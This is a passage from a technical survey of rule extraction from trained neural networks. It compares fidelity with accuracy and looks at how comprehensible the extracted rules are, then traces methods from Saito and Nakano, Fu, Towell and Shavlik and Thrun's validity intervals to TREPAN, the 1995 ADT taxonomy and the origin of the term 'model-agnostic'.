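Zhou's second step is stronger. Suppose the lender keeps using the network and reads the rules to find out which applicants the network treats wrongly. At 95 per cent fidelity, the most accurate rules possible correct 50 of the network's 100 errors. They are 95 per cent accurate, but the lender can't use them to find those 50 errors. The least accurate rules possible, at 85 per cent, reproduce all 100 errors, although they add 50 that the network does not make. Choosing the more accurate rules for this purpose would be a serious mistake.

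His ranking of the two goals is more doubtful. He treats the readable classifier as the main goal and understanding the network as secondary, because Andrews and colleagues wanted to give networks some ability to explain themselves. But a lender that wants its network to explain itself presumably plans to keep using it, so it needs fidelity. Craven's definition also requires a description of the network. Among the older motives, trust in a working network calls for rules *for* networks, while correcting an expert's rules or finding patterns in data mostly calls for rules *using* them.

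Fidelity can also help to produce an accurate classifier, even if it should not count toward the final score. Craven found that when networks predicted better than trees learned directly from the data, trees he had trained to imitate the networks were also more accurate than the directly trained ones. The networks' answers were evidently useful for training, even though some were wrong.

Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, agrees with Zhou that there is no coherent halfway point between the two goals, and extends the argument to agents, which are programs that choose a series of actions, such as driving a car. An agent's individual actions have no correct answers to compare with, so developers measure its success over a whole run. A small disagreement can matter much more for agents, because one different action puts the agent in a different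 situation, where the next action may differ as well.

High fidelity on recorded cases does not guarantee that an imitation will perform well when it replaces the original. Bewley and colleagues trained decision trees to imitate programs that drove a car. The largest trees matched the programs' actions in more than 99.9 per cent of unseen test cases, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Bewley also cites other researchers who trained a tree to imitate a program playing a Mario game. The tree's score levelled off about 30 per cent below the program's, and doubling the tree's size did not improve it.

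Fidelity becomes ambiguous for agents because a developer can measure it in the situations the original agent encounters, in those its imitation encounters, or in a selection chosen for their importance, and the results will usually differ. Bewley advises deciding on the purpose first. An imitation built to explain an agent should be used to study that agent, so there is no reason to test how well the imitation drives.

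Yedjour and colleagues (2018) combined the goals. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions, to search for rules that did well on fidelity, accuracy and comprehensibility. By the arithmetic in the lender example, this is reasonable while the rules are crude. Near the limit, the algorithm has to trade agreement with the network against agreement with the correct answers, and the user needs to know how it weighs the two.

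### Whether shorter rules are easier to understand

Comprehensibility is in both of Zhou's reduced lists, but it is the hardest of the four criteria to measure. According to Zhou, researchers measure it by counting the rules and the conditions in each rule. In *Comprehensibility of classification trees*, Piltaver and colleagues (2014) note that most learning algorithms similarly use a model's size, such as the number of leaves in a tree, because comprehensibility is subjective and ill-defined.

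Size is easy to compute, but it depends on the notation. Describing Craven's five-input unit takes three ordinary rules with nine conditions in all, or one rule with four conditions if "at least two of these three" is allowed. A decision tree for the same unit has six tests and seven leaves. All three versions give the same output for every input. The single rule is the simplest by rule count, but a loan officer might well prefer the three separate rules, any one of which is enough for approval.

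What the reader has to understand also matters. Piltaver and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, quote one definition that concerns the logic behind a prediction and another that concerns how well people grasp the whole classifier. A list of 200 short rules could do well on the first and badly on the second. An applicant who was refused needs only the rule that applied to their case, but an auditor has to consider all 200 and how they overlap.

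*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared how well people could solve a set of problems using four kinds of model: decision tables, which set out combinations of conditions and their outcomes in a grid; decision trees with two branches at each test; ordinary if-then rules; and oblique rules, whose conditions combine several features in a weighted sum. Decision tables did significantly better on accuracy, response time and users' confidence in their answers, and users also voted them the easiest to use.

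The study suggests that people will work faster and make fewer mistakes with a table than with a list of rules, even when both express the same classifier. Someone who extracts rules from a network could therefore make the result easier to use by changing its layout, without removing conditions or losing fidelity. A measure based on the number of rules may not capture this improvement.

Tables do not always work best. *The comprehension of knowledge bases as a factor of effectiveness of expert systems*, a Slovene experiment, compared four ways of displaying an expert system's knowledge: tables of rules, decision trees, three-dimensional graphs and numerical weights for each criterion. The trees had a marked advantage, including in users' ratings on seven-point scales. The best format may depend on the task, the design of the particular table or tree, and what users already know.

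Writing rules is a different task from reading them. In *An empirical investigation comparing IF-THEN rules and decision tables*, Halverson (1993) had thirty undergraduates program expert systems over eight weeks. After four weeks, the decision tables they wrote covered the possible cases significantly more consistently than the IF-THEN rules did. A table makes missing combinations easy to spot, which helps an author who must cover every case. A reader who only wants to know why the network rejected one application may not need the rest of the table.

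## Reading the weights or querying the network

Craven's five-input unit is small enough to work out by hand, but for a larger network, a program has to search for rules and check whether each candidate holds. It can check by running the network on chosen inputs or by calculating with the weights. Researchers tried both from the start. The choice resembles today's distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods, although the classes researchers defined in 1995 divide the methods slightly differently.

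### The number of possible rules

The five-input unit allowed 3⁵ = 243 possible sets of conditions. In general, n yes-or-no inputs allow 3ⁿ, so the lender's forty features allow about 12 quintillion.

For a single unit, the signs of the weights eliminate most of these rules. In the five-input unit, x1 has a positive weight, so a "yes" can only raise the total. Requiring x1 to be "no" can never help guarantee a true output, so the program can skip every rule with that condition. The opposite holds for x5, which has a negative weight. The program only has to decide whether to include one condition per input, which leaves 2ⁿ sets, or 32 for five inputs and about 1.1 trillion for forty.

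Craven points out that this saving depends on each input pushing the unit in only one direction. That condition fails in networks with hidden layers, so a search over the whole network again has to cover 3ⁿ possibilities. The shortcut for finding the lowest total fails there too.

The earliest programs therefore limited the length of the rules. With at most four conditions per rule, forty inputs give about 1.5 million candidate rules for a whole network and about 102,000 for a single unit. A computer can check that many, but the search will miss every rule that needs five or more conditions.

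### Testing a rule on the whole network

Saito and Nakano's program of 1988 looks for rules that lead directly from the inputs to an output. It starts with the shortest rules and works up to longer ones. The user sets one limit on the number of "yes" conditions and another on the number of "no" conditions, and the program considers only combinations that occur in the training data. According to Craven, it tests each candidate with two runs of the network:

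1. It sets the inputs that the rule requires to be yes to 1 and all the others to 0. The network should give the rule's class.
2. It then also sets the inputs that the rule requires to be no to 1. The network should no longer give that class.

A rule that passes both runs can still be wrong. Take a unit whose output is true when this total is above zero:

total = 2 × x1 − 2 × x2 − 2 × x3 − 2 × x4 − 1

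The output is true only if x1 is yes and the other three inputs are all no. A program that allows at most two "no" conditions per rule cannot form this rule. Its test accepts "x1 is yes, x2 is no, x3 is no" because the total is 1 on the first run and −3 on the second, as the test requires. This rule is too general, because when x1 and x4 are yes and the other two are no, the total is −1 and the output is false. The program missed this case because it never tried x4 as yes.

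The limits also did not keep the rule sets short. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) report that Saito and Nakano obtained more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs, although no rule had more than four conditions.

Gallant's test never accepts an invalid rule, but it requires access to the weights. It fixes the inputs in the rule and lets every other input take any allowed value. It then uses the weights to calculate the lowest and highest activation each hidden unit could have, and uses those ranges to calculate the lowest and highest activation of the output. If the whole output range lies on the correct side of the threshold, the rule is valid.

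However, the test also rejects some valid rules. Suppose a rule leaves an input x open, and x feeds two hidden units, h1 and h2. h1 is close to 1 when x is yes and close to 0 when x is no, and h2 does the reverse. The output's total is 4 × h1 + 4 × h2 − 1. Exactly one hidden unit is on at any time, so the total is always about 3 and the output is always true. Gallant's test calculates a range of roughly 0 to 1 for each hidden unit separately, then combines the ranges as if both units could be off or both on at once. This gives a total from about −1 to 7, and because that range includes negative values, the test cannot confirm the rule.

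### Searching one unit at a time

Fu's 1991 method avoids the larger search by analysing each hidden and output unit separately. It assumes that every unit is either on (activation near 1) or off (activation near 0). It then searches for sets of conditions that guarantee that a unit is on, using the sign of each weight to choose the form of each condition. Like Saito and Nakano, Fu limited the length of the rules.

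Sethi and Yoo later showed that trying the largest weights first saves further work. In the five-input unit, x1 has the largest weight, 6. If x1 is yes and everything else is as unfavourable as possible, the total is 6 − 4 − 9 = −7. Since x1 alone is not enough, no other single condition can be, and the program can skip the rest. The best pair, x1 and x2, reaches only −3, which rules out all the other pairs. Among sets of three, x1 is enough when combined with any two of "x2 is yes", "x3 is yes" and "x5 is no", which gives the three rules from the worked example. Those three conditions without x1 reach only −1. Even with this shortcut, the number of sets to test can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

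The program then combines the rules for single units, which Craven calls "local" rules. If one rule turns on a hidden unit when x1 and x2 are yes, and another makes the output true when that unit is on, the combined rule makes the output true when x1 and x2 are yes.

Craven doubts that this works well for ordinary networks. Hidden units often use intermediate activations, so a rule that treats them as on or off can misdescribe them. If the network uses a distributed representation, a separate rule for each unit may mean little to the reader. The number of rules also tends to grow with the number of units, even when the larger network has learned nothing more complicated.

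### Grouping weights into m-of-n rules

The three rules for the five-input unit merge into one m-of-n rule, "x1 and 2 of {x2, x3, not x5}", and the weights show why. Those of x2, x3 and x5 are 4, 4 and −4, so these inputs matter equally. If "x5 is no" counts as a condition in place of "x5 is yes", its weight becomes +4 and the constant falls from −9 to −13:

total = 6 × x1 + 4 × (how many of "x2 yes", "x3 yes" and "x5 no" hold) − 13

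When x1 is yes, it takes two of the three conditions to bring the total above zero. When x1 is no, the total is only −1 even if all three hold. Longer lists save more rules. For example, a "5 of 10" rule replaces 252 ordinary rules.

Towell and Shavlik noticed such patterns in the long lists that their own version of the unit-by-unit search produced, and designed a method that looks for them directly. Suppose a trained unit has a constant of −4.5 and six yes-or-no inputs, a to f, with weights 7.2, 7.0, 2.6, 2.5, 2.4 and 0.3. The method has six steps:

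1. **Cluster.** It repeatedly merges the closest weights or groups of weights until no two groups are within 0.25 of each other. This gives {a, b}, {c, d, e} and {f}.
2. **Average.** It replaces each weight with its group's average. The weights are now 7.1, 7.1, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 0.3.
3. **Eliminate.** It removes groups that cannot change whether the unit is on. Without f, the highest total that leaves the unit off is 2.5 − 4.5 = −2, and an extra 0.3 cannot lift that above zero, so f goes. The method also removes any group that proves unnecessary for every training example.
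4. **Optimise.** The earlier steps may have changed when units switch on, so the method freezes the weights and retrains only the constants. Suppose the constant stays at −4.5.
5. **Extract.** It writes the unit as a weighted rule: the unit is on if 7.1 × (number true of {a, b}) + 2.5 × (number true of {c, d, e}) is more than 4.5.
6. **Simplify.** It looks for combinations that pass the threshold and finds two rules without weights: "1 of {a, b}" and "2 of {c, d, e}".

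The same unit would need five ordinary rules: a; b; c and d; c and e; d and e. If the last step would produce more than five rules, the method keeps the weighted version. The method's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links into a unit, whereas the time needed to search all subsets grows exponentially.

### Starting from an expert's rules

The method relies on weights falling into groups, which may not happen in an ordinary trained network. Towell and Shavlik therefore used knowledge-based networks, which start from an expert's rules. Their program KBANN turns each conclusion in the rules into a unit and each condition into a link with a large weight, positive if the condition must hold and negative if it must not. If several rules lead to the same conclusion, it adds a unit for each rule. It also adds links with small weights so training can use evidence the expert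 left out. The large weights start in neat groups and mostly stay grouped after training.

One of their test problems was recognising promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. The initial rules, taken from the biological literature, required "contact" and "conformation". Contact required one pattern about 35 positions before the start of the gene and another about 10 positions before it. KBANN created units with these names. Towell and Shavlik found that the units usually kept their meanings during training, so the extracted rules could use the biologists' terms.

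The data were 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. The initial rules recognised none of the promoters, so they classified half of the sequences correctly. The other problem was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a DNA sequence that a cell keeps and the parts it removes when making a protein. Towell and Shavlik used 1,000 sequences and 21 textbook rules for this problem, and the rules were right 61 per cent of the time.

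They compared their m-of-n rules with the trained networks and with the output of four other methods:

- SUBSET, their version of the search for ordinary rules unit by unit.
- EITHER, which revises an expert's rules directly, without a network.
- C4.5, which learns decision trees from the examples alone and converts them to rules.
- LINUS, which gives C4.5 the conclusions of the expert's rules as extra features.

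To measure accuracy, they split the data into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, using each part once as the test set, and repeated the procedure ten times. The EITHER results came from another researcher's thesis and covered only the promoter problem, because EITHER could not handle the negations in the splice-junction rules.

On promoters, the m-of-n rules were significantly more accurate than the rules from any other method, and about as accurate as the networks. Alexander and Mozer report in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction* that Towell and Shavlik's promoter rules were 93 to 96 per cent accurate. On splice junctions, the m-of-n rules had no significant advantage over C4.5 or LINUS, and SUBSET did much worse than all three.

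The results therefore give stronger support for using m-of-n rules instead of long lists of ordinary rules than for extracting rules from networks instead of learning them directly. Both problems also concern DNA, which may suit m-of-n rules especially well. Towell and Shavlik note that a protein can attach to a promoter at several points, and that the promoter can work if enough of those bonds form.

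On the splice-junction training examples, the m-of-n rules agreed with the network in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 86 per cent for SUBSET. The m-of-n rules agreed with the network in 95 per cent of the cases it got right but only 31 per cent of those it got wrong. They make a good classifier, but someone who reads them to find out where the network fails will miss most of its errors, which is why Zhou's distinction between rules *for* a network and rules *using* one matters here.

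Towell and Shavlik also tested how hard it is to recover the correct rules when the expert's rules are slightly wrong, by giving KBANN deliberately flawed rules for artificial problems with known answers. In all but one of the conditions they compared, the m-of-n method found the right answer from fewer training examples than the network needed. They take this as support for their view that extraction removes weak links that fit chance patterns in the training data. The comparison leaves out seven flawed rule sets for the harder problem. The network could not learn even its training examples when it started from these, so starting from an expert's rules can hinder learning as well as help it.

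SUBSET produced 322 promoter rules with 1,582 conditions. When Towell and Shavlik trained a network on all the promoter examples, their method reduced its roughly 3,000 links to nine rules. They call these rules "somewhat murky" because most are still weighted sums. The rules leave out conformation, as EITHER had, which suggests that conformation matters less than the biologists had thought.

Alexander and Mozer object that weighted sums may be too detailed for people to interpret. Their own method compares a unit's weights with templates, each representing the ideal weights for one m-of-n rule, and picks the closest. A unit with ten inputs could compute 393,660 such rules, but the method needs only about 30 templates because, for each pair of m and n, it considers only the inputs with the n largest weights. On promoters it produced one rule, which requires at least five matches at thirteen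 positions. A biologist could remember that rule, but it was 87.6 per cent accurate, compared with 94.2 per cent for the networks.

### Proving a rule with validity intervals

Both of these methods describe units one at a time. Thrun argues in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* that this fails when single hidden units have no clear meaning, and that requiring networks to be designed for easy extraction would exclude most networks already in use. His validity interval analysis (VIA) produces rules that relate the inputs directly to the output.

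VIA proves a rule by contradiction. It assumes that the rule's conditions hold and that the network nevertheless gives the opposite answer, and then tries to show that no set of activations fits both assumptions. To do so, it assigns each unit an interval, which is the range of activations still possible, and narrows the intervals in two directions:

- In the forward phase, it uses the intervals in one layer to calculate the lowest and highest totals that the units in the next layer can have.
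- In the backward phase, it uses the intervals in the later layer to exclude activations in the earlier one.

Both phases use linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under given constraints. The intervals can only shrink or stay the same. If they become impossible to satisfy, no input that meets the rule's conditions can produce the opposite answer, so the rule is valid. If they stop shrinking without a contradiction, the rule remains unproven.

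The backward phase lets VIA confirm the rule that Gallant's test could not confirm, where the output's total was 4 × h1 + 4 × h2 − 1. If the output were false, h1 and h2 together could be at most 0.25, so each would have to be nearly off. But h1 is nearly off only when x is closer to no, and h2 only when x is closer to yes. No value of x satisfies both, so the output cannot be false.

Thrun's program can find rules worth testing by starting from a single training case, for which the rule is trivially true, and gradually widening the conditions as long as VIA can still prove the rule. It can also start from a general rule such as "everything is in this class" and split it into narrower rules until they hold.

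Thrun tried widening on a network that had learned how a robot arm moves, to find which joint positions were safe and which would drive the arm into the table. Under one rule, the arm is safe if the second joint is at no more than 90.5 degrees and the third at no more than 27.3. This rule ignored the other three joints and covered 17.1 per cent of all joint positions. Near the table, the rules became much narrower. In Thrun's results table, the first 100 rules covered 47.8 per cent of the positions and the first 10,000 covered 84.4 per cent. However, he writes in the text that eleven rules covered more than half, which does not fit those figures.

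All 10,000 of those rules are provably true of the network, but there are too many for anyone to read. Thrun doubted that any technique could turn arbitrary networks into compact and accurate rules, and wrote that "Neural networks are their own best description." VIA can also be slow, and it fails to confirm some valid rules because it analyses each layer of weights separately.

### The 1995 taxonomy

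By the mid-1990s there were enough of these methods to need sorting. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed a taxonomy in their 1995 *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. It compares methods by five criteria:

- **Expressive power:** the kind of rule a method produces, such as ordinary if-then rules or m-of-n rules.
- **Quality:** the accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility of the rules.
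- **Translucency:** how far the method looks inside the network.
- **Algorithmic complexity:** how much computation the method needs.
- **Portability:** how widely the method applies across types of network and training procedures.

Translucency became the best-known criterion because it divides the methods into three classes. A decompositional method extracts rules for each hidden and output unit from its weights and then combines them into rules for the network. A pedagogical method treats the network as a whole and relates its inputs directly to its outputs. An eclectic method combines the two approaches, for example by using information from the weights to guide an algorithm that learns rules from examples.

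*Towards Developing the Piece-Wise Linear Neural Network Algorithm for Rule Extraction* still divides methods into the three classes by translucency and credits the 1995 survey. Others used only part of the scheme. For example, Corbett-Clark (1998), in *Explanation from Neural Networks*, sorted methods into only two classes, decompositional and pedagogical.

The scheme's creators soon returned to it with colleagues. In *The truth is in there*, Tickle, Golea and colleagues (1997) wrote that people might want to know either how a network reached a specific decision or everything it had learned, and called for a more rigorous taxonomy. In *The truth will come to light*, Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) called the scheme the ADT taxonomy, after its creators' initials. They observed that most techniques extracted rules from feedforward networks, in which signals travel only from input to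 output. They extended the taxonomy to other networks, such as recurrent networks, which contain loops, and to explanations other than rules.

### How far the old classes match the current terms

Later writers often treat the 1995 classes as older names for current ones. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Schwalbe and Finzel equate pedagogical with model-agnostic, decompositional with model-specific, and eclectic with a hybrid class that can access only part of the model's inner workings. They take the older names from a 2005 work by Yao. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) likewise uses "black-box" and "pedagogical" as synonyms.

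As a test, the table classifies the early methods by the 1995 definitions and by whether checking a rule requires the weights.

| Method | What its rules describe | Class by the 1995 definitions | Needs the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saito and Nakano's two runs | The whole network | Pedagogical | No |
| Gallant's interval test | The whole network | Pedagogical | Yes |
| Thrun's VIA | The whole network | Pedagogical | Yes |
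| Fu's search | Single units | Decompositional | Yes |
| Towell and Shavlik's m-of-n method | Single units | Decompositional | Yes |

Saito and Nakano's test is the only one in the table that fits the current definition of a model-agnostic method. It would work on any classifier with yes-or-no inputs, including a vendor's secret formula. Craven nevertheless lists their method among those that require a particular kind of hidden unit, so Saito and Nakano may not have intended it to be general. Neither of the two runs he describes depends on that requirement.

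VIA is the clearest mismatch. The 1995 *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* cites Thrun's earlier report on extracting provably correct rules. By the survey's definition, VIA is pedagogical, because its rules relate inputs to outputs and Thrun presents it as a way of analysing networks as a whole. Schwalbe and Finzel call VIA model-agnostic and describe it as refining pairs of input and output intervals. That describes its rules fairly, but the calculation also uses intervals for the hidden units and every weight and constant in the network. Each unit's activation must also rise steadily with its total input, so that VIA can work backward from an activation to the totals that might have produced it. Schwalbe and Finzel define a model-agnostic method as one that needs access only to inputs and outputs, so by their definition VIA is model-specific.

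The eclectic class also differs somewhat from its modern counterpart. Schwalbe and Finzel's example is DeepRED, which works backward through a network and fits decision trees that link the outputs of each layer to those of the layer before. It resembles a decompositional method because it describes the network piece by piece and then combines the descriptions. But it learns each description from recorded activations, much as a pedagogical method learns from the outputs of a whole network. However it is classified, DeepRED requires access to the network's internals, so it is model-specific.

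The 1995 terms "decompositional" and "pedagogical" only partly match the modern terms "model-specific" and "model-agnostic". Every decompositional method is model-specific, because it needs access to the network's units to describe them. Every model-agnostic method of rule extraction is pedagogical, because it can only relate the inputs and outputs it observes. But a pedagogical method may be model-specific, as Gallant's and Thrun's are. The 1995 classes depend largely on which part of the network the rules describe, while the modern ones depend on what access a method needs.

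A lender whose vendor keeps the weights secret could run Saito and Nakano's test but neither Gallant's nor Thrun's, although all three are pedagogical. A rule with four conditions on forty yes-or-no features leaves 36 features open, so about 69 billion different applicants satisfy it. The lender could query the network about only a small sample of them, which wouldn't prove the rule. With the weights, VIA can sometimes prove it for all of them at once.

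## From methods for one kind of model to methods for any model

Saito and Nakano's two-run test would have worked on any classifier with yes-or-no inputs, but they used it only on neural networks. In the mid-1990s Craven and his supervisor, Jude Shavlik, set out to build an extraction method that did not use a network's weights. Other researchers developed similar methods for models other than neural networks, and by 2016 such methods had a common name, "model-agnostic".

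### Extraction as a learning problem

Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, treated rule extraction as a learning problem instead of a search through possible rules. A learning algorithm usually has only the labelled examples it is given, but one that is learning to imitate a trained network can also create new inputs and run the network to label them. In their experiments, this was more efficient than the search-based methods.

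The 1994 method relied on subset queries, which ask whether every input in a given region belongs to the same class. The lender might ask whether its network approves everyone with a steady income and savings. Craven points out in his thesis that this amounts to testing a rule. Answering such a query is easy for a single unit, but a network with hidden layers requires a procedure such as Thrun's validity interval analysis, which uses the network's weights.

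For his next method he switched to membership queries, which require only the model's classification of a chosen input. Anyone who can run a model can answer such a query, whatever the model's internal structure. This change, more than the idea of learning from queries, made the method independent of neural networks.

### How TREPAN builds a tree

Craven and Shavlik (1996) introduced the new method, TREPAN (short for "trees parroting networks"), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. The thesis describes a version with larger samples and larger trees.

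TREPAN grows a decision tree from the top node down, much as C4.5 does, but learns from the network's decisions instead of the correct answers. Suppose the lender supplies its forty-feature network and 2,000 past applications. TREPAN first runs the network on all 2,000 and records its decisions, right or wrong. Learning theorists call a network used in this way an oracle.

An ordinary tree learner has less data at each successive level of the tree because every test divides the applications. Perhaps only 30 of the 2,000 reach a node four levels down, and a test chosen from 30 applications may reflect chance. TREPAN therefore sets a minimum sample size for every node, and most of the thesis experiments used 10,000. At this node it would generate another 9,970 applications and run the network on each.

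TREPAN must generate applications that would reach the node. Suppose reaching it requires a steady income and at least one of two conditions, savings or no missed payment. TREPAN fixes steady income at "yes". For the other requirement, it picks one of the two conditions at random, favouring the more common one, and fixes that too. If 40 per cent of past applicants have savings and 80 per cent have missed no payment, it picks savings a third of the time. It then draws a value for every other feature separately, according to how often each value occurs in the training data. For numerical features, it draws from a smooth curve fitted to the training values.

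Craven's claim that the generated cases follow the features' joint distribution under the node's constraints is only roughly true. If savings and missed payments are independent, about 45 per cent of the applicants who meet the requirement have savings, but this procedure gives savings to 60 per cent of the cases it generates. The network still labels every case correctly.

To choose a test, TREPAN starts with the single condition that has the highest information gain, the one whose result most reduces uncertainty about the class. It then tries to build an m-of-n test by adding conditions one at a time, either leaving m unchanged or raising it by one. For example, it can move from "savings" to "1 of {savings, no missed payment}" or "2 of {savings, no missed payment}". It keeps the two best candidates at each step and accepts an addition only if the new test divides the cases in a significantly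 different way. A feature cannot appear in two m-of-n tests on the same path, because generating cases that satisfy both could become very hard.

Since the user wants a small tree, the order of growth matters. TREPAN expands the node with the highest score:

score = reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. The score, reach × (1 − fidelity), is therefore the share of all cases that arrive at the node and on which the tree and the network disagree. A node that receives 40 per cent of cases with 95 per cent fidelity scores 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. One that receives 10 per cent of cases with 60 per cent fidelity scores 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so TREPAN expands it first.

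TREPAN makes a node a leaf when it estimates with high confidence that almost all cases reaching the node belong to one class. The user also sets a limit on the number of tests in the whole tree, which was 31 in most of the thesis experiments. TREPAN sets aside some training examples, measures the fidelity of each successive tree on them, and returns the tree with the highest fidelity.

To test whether this order of growth helped, Craven compared it with growing the tree one full level at a time. On six data sets, the two methods produced trees of similar fidelity. The main benefit of the scoring formula was that users could stop growing the tree at any size they liked.

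### TREPAN compared with a method that reads the weights

Before TREPAN, Craven had adapted Towell and Shavlik's m-of-n method to ordinary networks. His version, MofN-SWS, changes the training so that the weights into each unit tend to form groups, then extracts rules for each unit. Craven's thesis applies both methods to the same networks, comparing MofN-SWS, which uses the weights, with TREPAN, which only runs the network.

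One of the two data sets, NETtalk, covers English pronunciation, and the task is to predict which of five stress classes a letter belongs to from that letter and the three on either side. The other is a set of 468 DNA sequences, larger and more complex than the promoter data Towell and Shavlik had used. As a baseline, C4.5 learned trees directly from the correct answers. The figures are percentages, averaged over ten test sets.

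| Method | NETtalk accuracy | Promoter accuracy | NETtalk fidelity | Promoter fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 87.0 | 92.1 | – | – |
| TREPAN | 84.8 | 89.1 | 92.1 | 91.7 |
| MofN-SWS | 83.0 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 89.3 |
| C4.5 trees | 80.9 | 83.1 | – | – |

The C4.5 trees were significantly less accurate than all three alternatives on both data sets. The networks were significantly more accurate than both extraction methods on NETtalk, but not on promoters. The only significant difference in the table between TREPAN and MofN-SWS is in fidelity on promoters, where TREPAN is 2.4 points higher.

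Ignoring the weights therefore did not make TREPAN measurably worse, although these results hardly show that it helped. The difference in size was much larger on NETtalk, where the TREPAN trees mentioned features 72 times on average and the MofN-SWS rules 662 times. On promoters, both averaged about 120 mentions.

The comparison covers only two data sets, and the same person designed both methods. TREPAN's advantage over trees learned directly from data also depends on which tree learner it is compared with. In another of Craven's experiments on NETtalk, a tree learner that used m-of-n tests but no network reached 85.3 per cent, significantly above TREPAN's 83.9. Craven attributes the difference largely to the limit on the size of TREPAN's trees.

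### Portability, generality and "any other learned model"

The 1995 taxonomy's criterion of "portability" covered different neural networks and ways of training them, but no other kinds of model. Craven used nearly the same criterion, "generality", which he defined as requiring no special training and placing no restrictions on a network's architecture. MofN-SWS does badly on generality because it needs specially trained networks and units that behave almost like on-off switches.

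His claim for TREPAN went further than either definition. The thesis abstract says that TREPAN can describe a trained network "or any other learned model". A later chapter gives two conditions: the model must take a list of feature values as input, and it must output classes or something that can be turned into classes.

Craven tested the second condition on two networks that other researchers had trained without planning to extract rules from them. One predicted the next day's change in the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. TREPAN described only whether the network predicted a rise or a fall, and agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time.

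The other network controlled a lift in a simulated ten-storey building by estimating the value of stopping at the next floor and the value of continuing. TREPAN approximated the network's choice of action with a decision tree. A tree with four tests matched the network's choice in 89 to 92 per cent of situations, and most of the mismatches occurred where the two values were almost equal.

The claim about other kinds of model had less experimental support. Apart from single networks, the thesis covers only ensembles of twenty networks, which combined their predictions to diagnose faults in telephone lines. Craven and Shavlik wrote that TREPAN could also describe nearest-neighbour classifiers, which classify a case by its most similar past cases, but they did not test this. Their reasoning is still sound, because no step of the algorithm uses a network's weights or units.

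Later surveys place TREPAN in two different categories, both of them correct. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) lists it among pedagogical methods for neural networks, while Schwalbe and Finzel call it a standard candidate for model-agnostic tree extraction.

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes a much later method by Lou and colleagues as "probably the first attempt of an agnostic solution". The survey defines an agnostic method as one that can explain any type of black box, and the 1996 thesis already describes such a method. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) states that TREPAN can handle only two classes, but NETtalk has five classes and the telephone problem has three.

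### Other methods that need only predictions

Some researchers who studied neural networks without extracting rules had also treated them as black boxes. Craven describes a method that Goh published in 1993, which does not use the network's weights. It takes each training example, varies one feature across its whole range in small steps, and records how much the network's output changes. Averaging these changes over all the examples gives a curve for that feature.

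In 1998 Pedro Domingos described combined multiple models (CMM), a method for making ensembles easier to understand. An ensemble of rule sets often predicts better than a single one, but dozens of overlapping rule sets are hard for people to follow. CMM generates new examples, labels them with the ensemble, and learns one rule set from these and the original data. The procedure resembles TREPAN's, but Domingos mainly wanted an accurate classifier that people could read, so in Zhou's terms he was extracting rules *using* a model.

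Rule extraction also spread to support vector machines, which separate classes with a boundary that depends on only some of the training cases. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* reports that Barakat and Diederich used C4.5 in 2004 to extract decision trees from these models. Diederich had helped create the 1995 taxonomy, whose definitions fit support vector machines awkwardly because these models have no hidden units to describe one by one. The same survey lists two other tree extractors, ANN-DT and DecText, that were designed for neural networks but work on any black box.

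Statisticians reached the same kind of method from a different starting point, ensembles of decision trees. In 2001 Leo Breiman introduced random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, together with the shuffling test now called permutation importance:

importance = error after shuffling − error before shuffling

If the lender's network is wrong on 10 per cent of applications, and on 18 per cent after the incomes are shuffled, income has an importance of 8 percentage points. Breiman's own procedure was specific to random forests, because it tested each tree on the training cases left out when that tree was grown. But any model can be rerun on data with one column shuffled, so the measure works for other models too.

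In the same year Jerome Friedman introduced partial dependence for boosted trees, an ensemble in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Partial dependence shows how the average prediction changes with a feature. For a value v of the chosen feature, it is

PD(v) = (1/n) × the sum, over all n cases, of the model's prediction with the feature set to v

For example, take the lender's original three-feature unit and suppose the eight possible applicants are equally common. If we change all eight records to show no missed payment, the unit approves the four applicants with a steady income, or 50 per cent. If we change them all to show one, it approves only the two with both a steady income and savings, or 25 per cent. On average, a missed payment lowers the approval rate by 25 percentage points.

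Goh had done something close to this in 1993. He recorded the size of each change and ignored its direction, so his curve shows how strongly a feature matters but not whether it helps or hurts the applicant.

### The argument for "model-agnostic"

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) named and defended the approach in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. They describe two ways of explaining a model while treating it as a black box: learning a readable model from its predictions, or changing its inputs and observing the effect. They cite Craven and Shavlik's 1996 paper as an example of the first, so they knew the approach already existed when they named it. They also review LIME, their own method, which combines the two.

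The earliest use found of "model-agnostic" for explanations is from 2016, in this paper and in LIME's full name. "Agnostic" was already a term in machine learning. Craven's thesis discusses "agnostic" learning, a theoretical framework from 1992 in which the learner assumes nothing about the process that labelled the examples and aims only to come close to the best model of a chosen kind. Craven thought this suited rule extraction, where the goal might be the most faithful tree with at most five nodes. In the 2016 sense, by contrast, the explainer assumes nothing about the type of model it explains. The 2016 paper does not mention the older use.

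Ribeiro and colleagues argued against the common view that people who want explanations should use only readable models. They objected that this restricts the choice of model and sometimes greatly reduces accuracy. For instance, a short set of rules is unlikely to classify sentences correctly as positive or negative, given the size of the vocabulary and complications such as negation.

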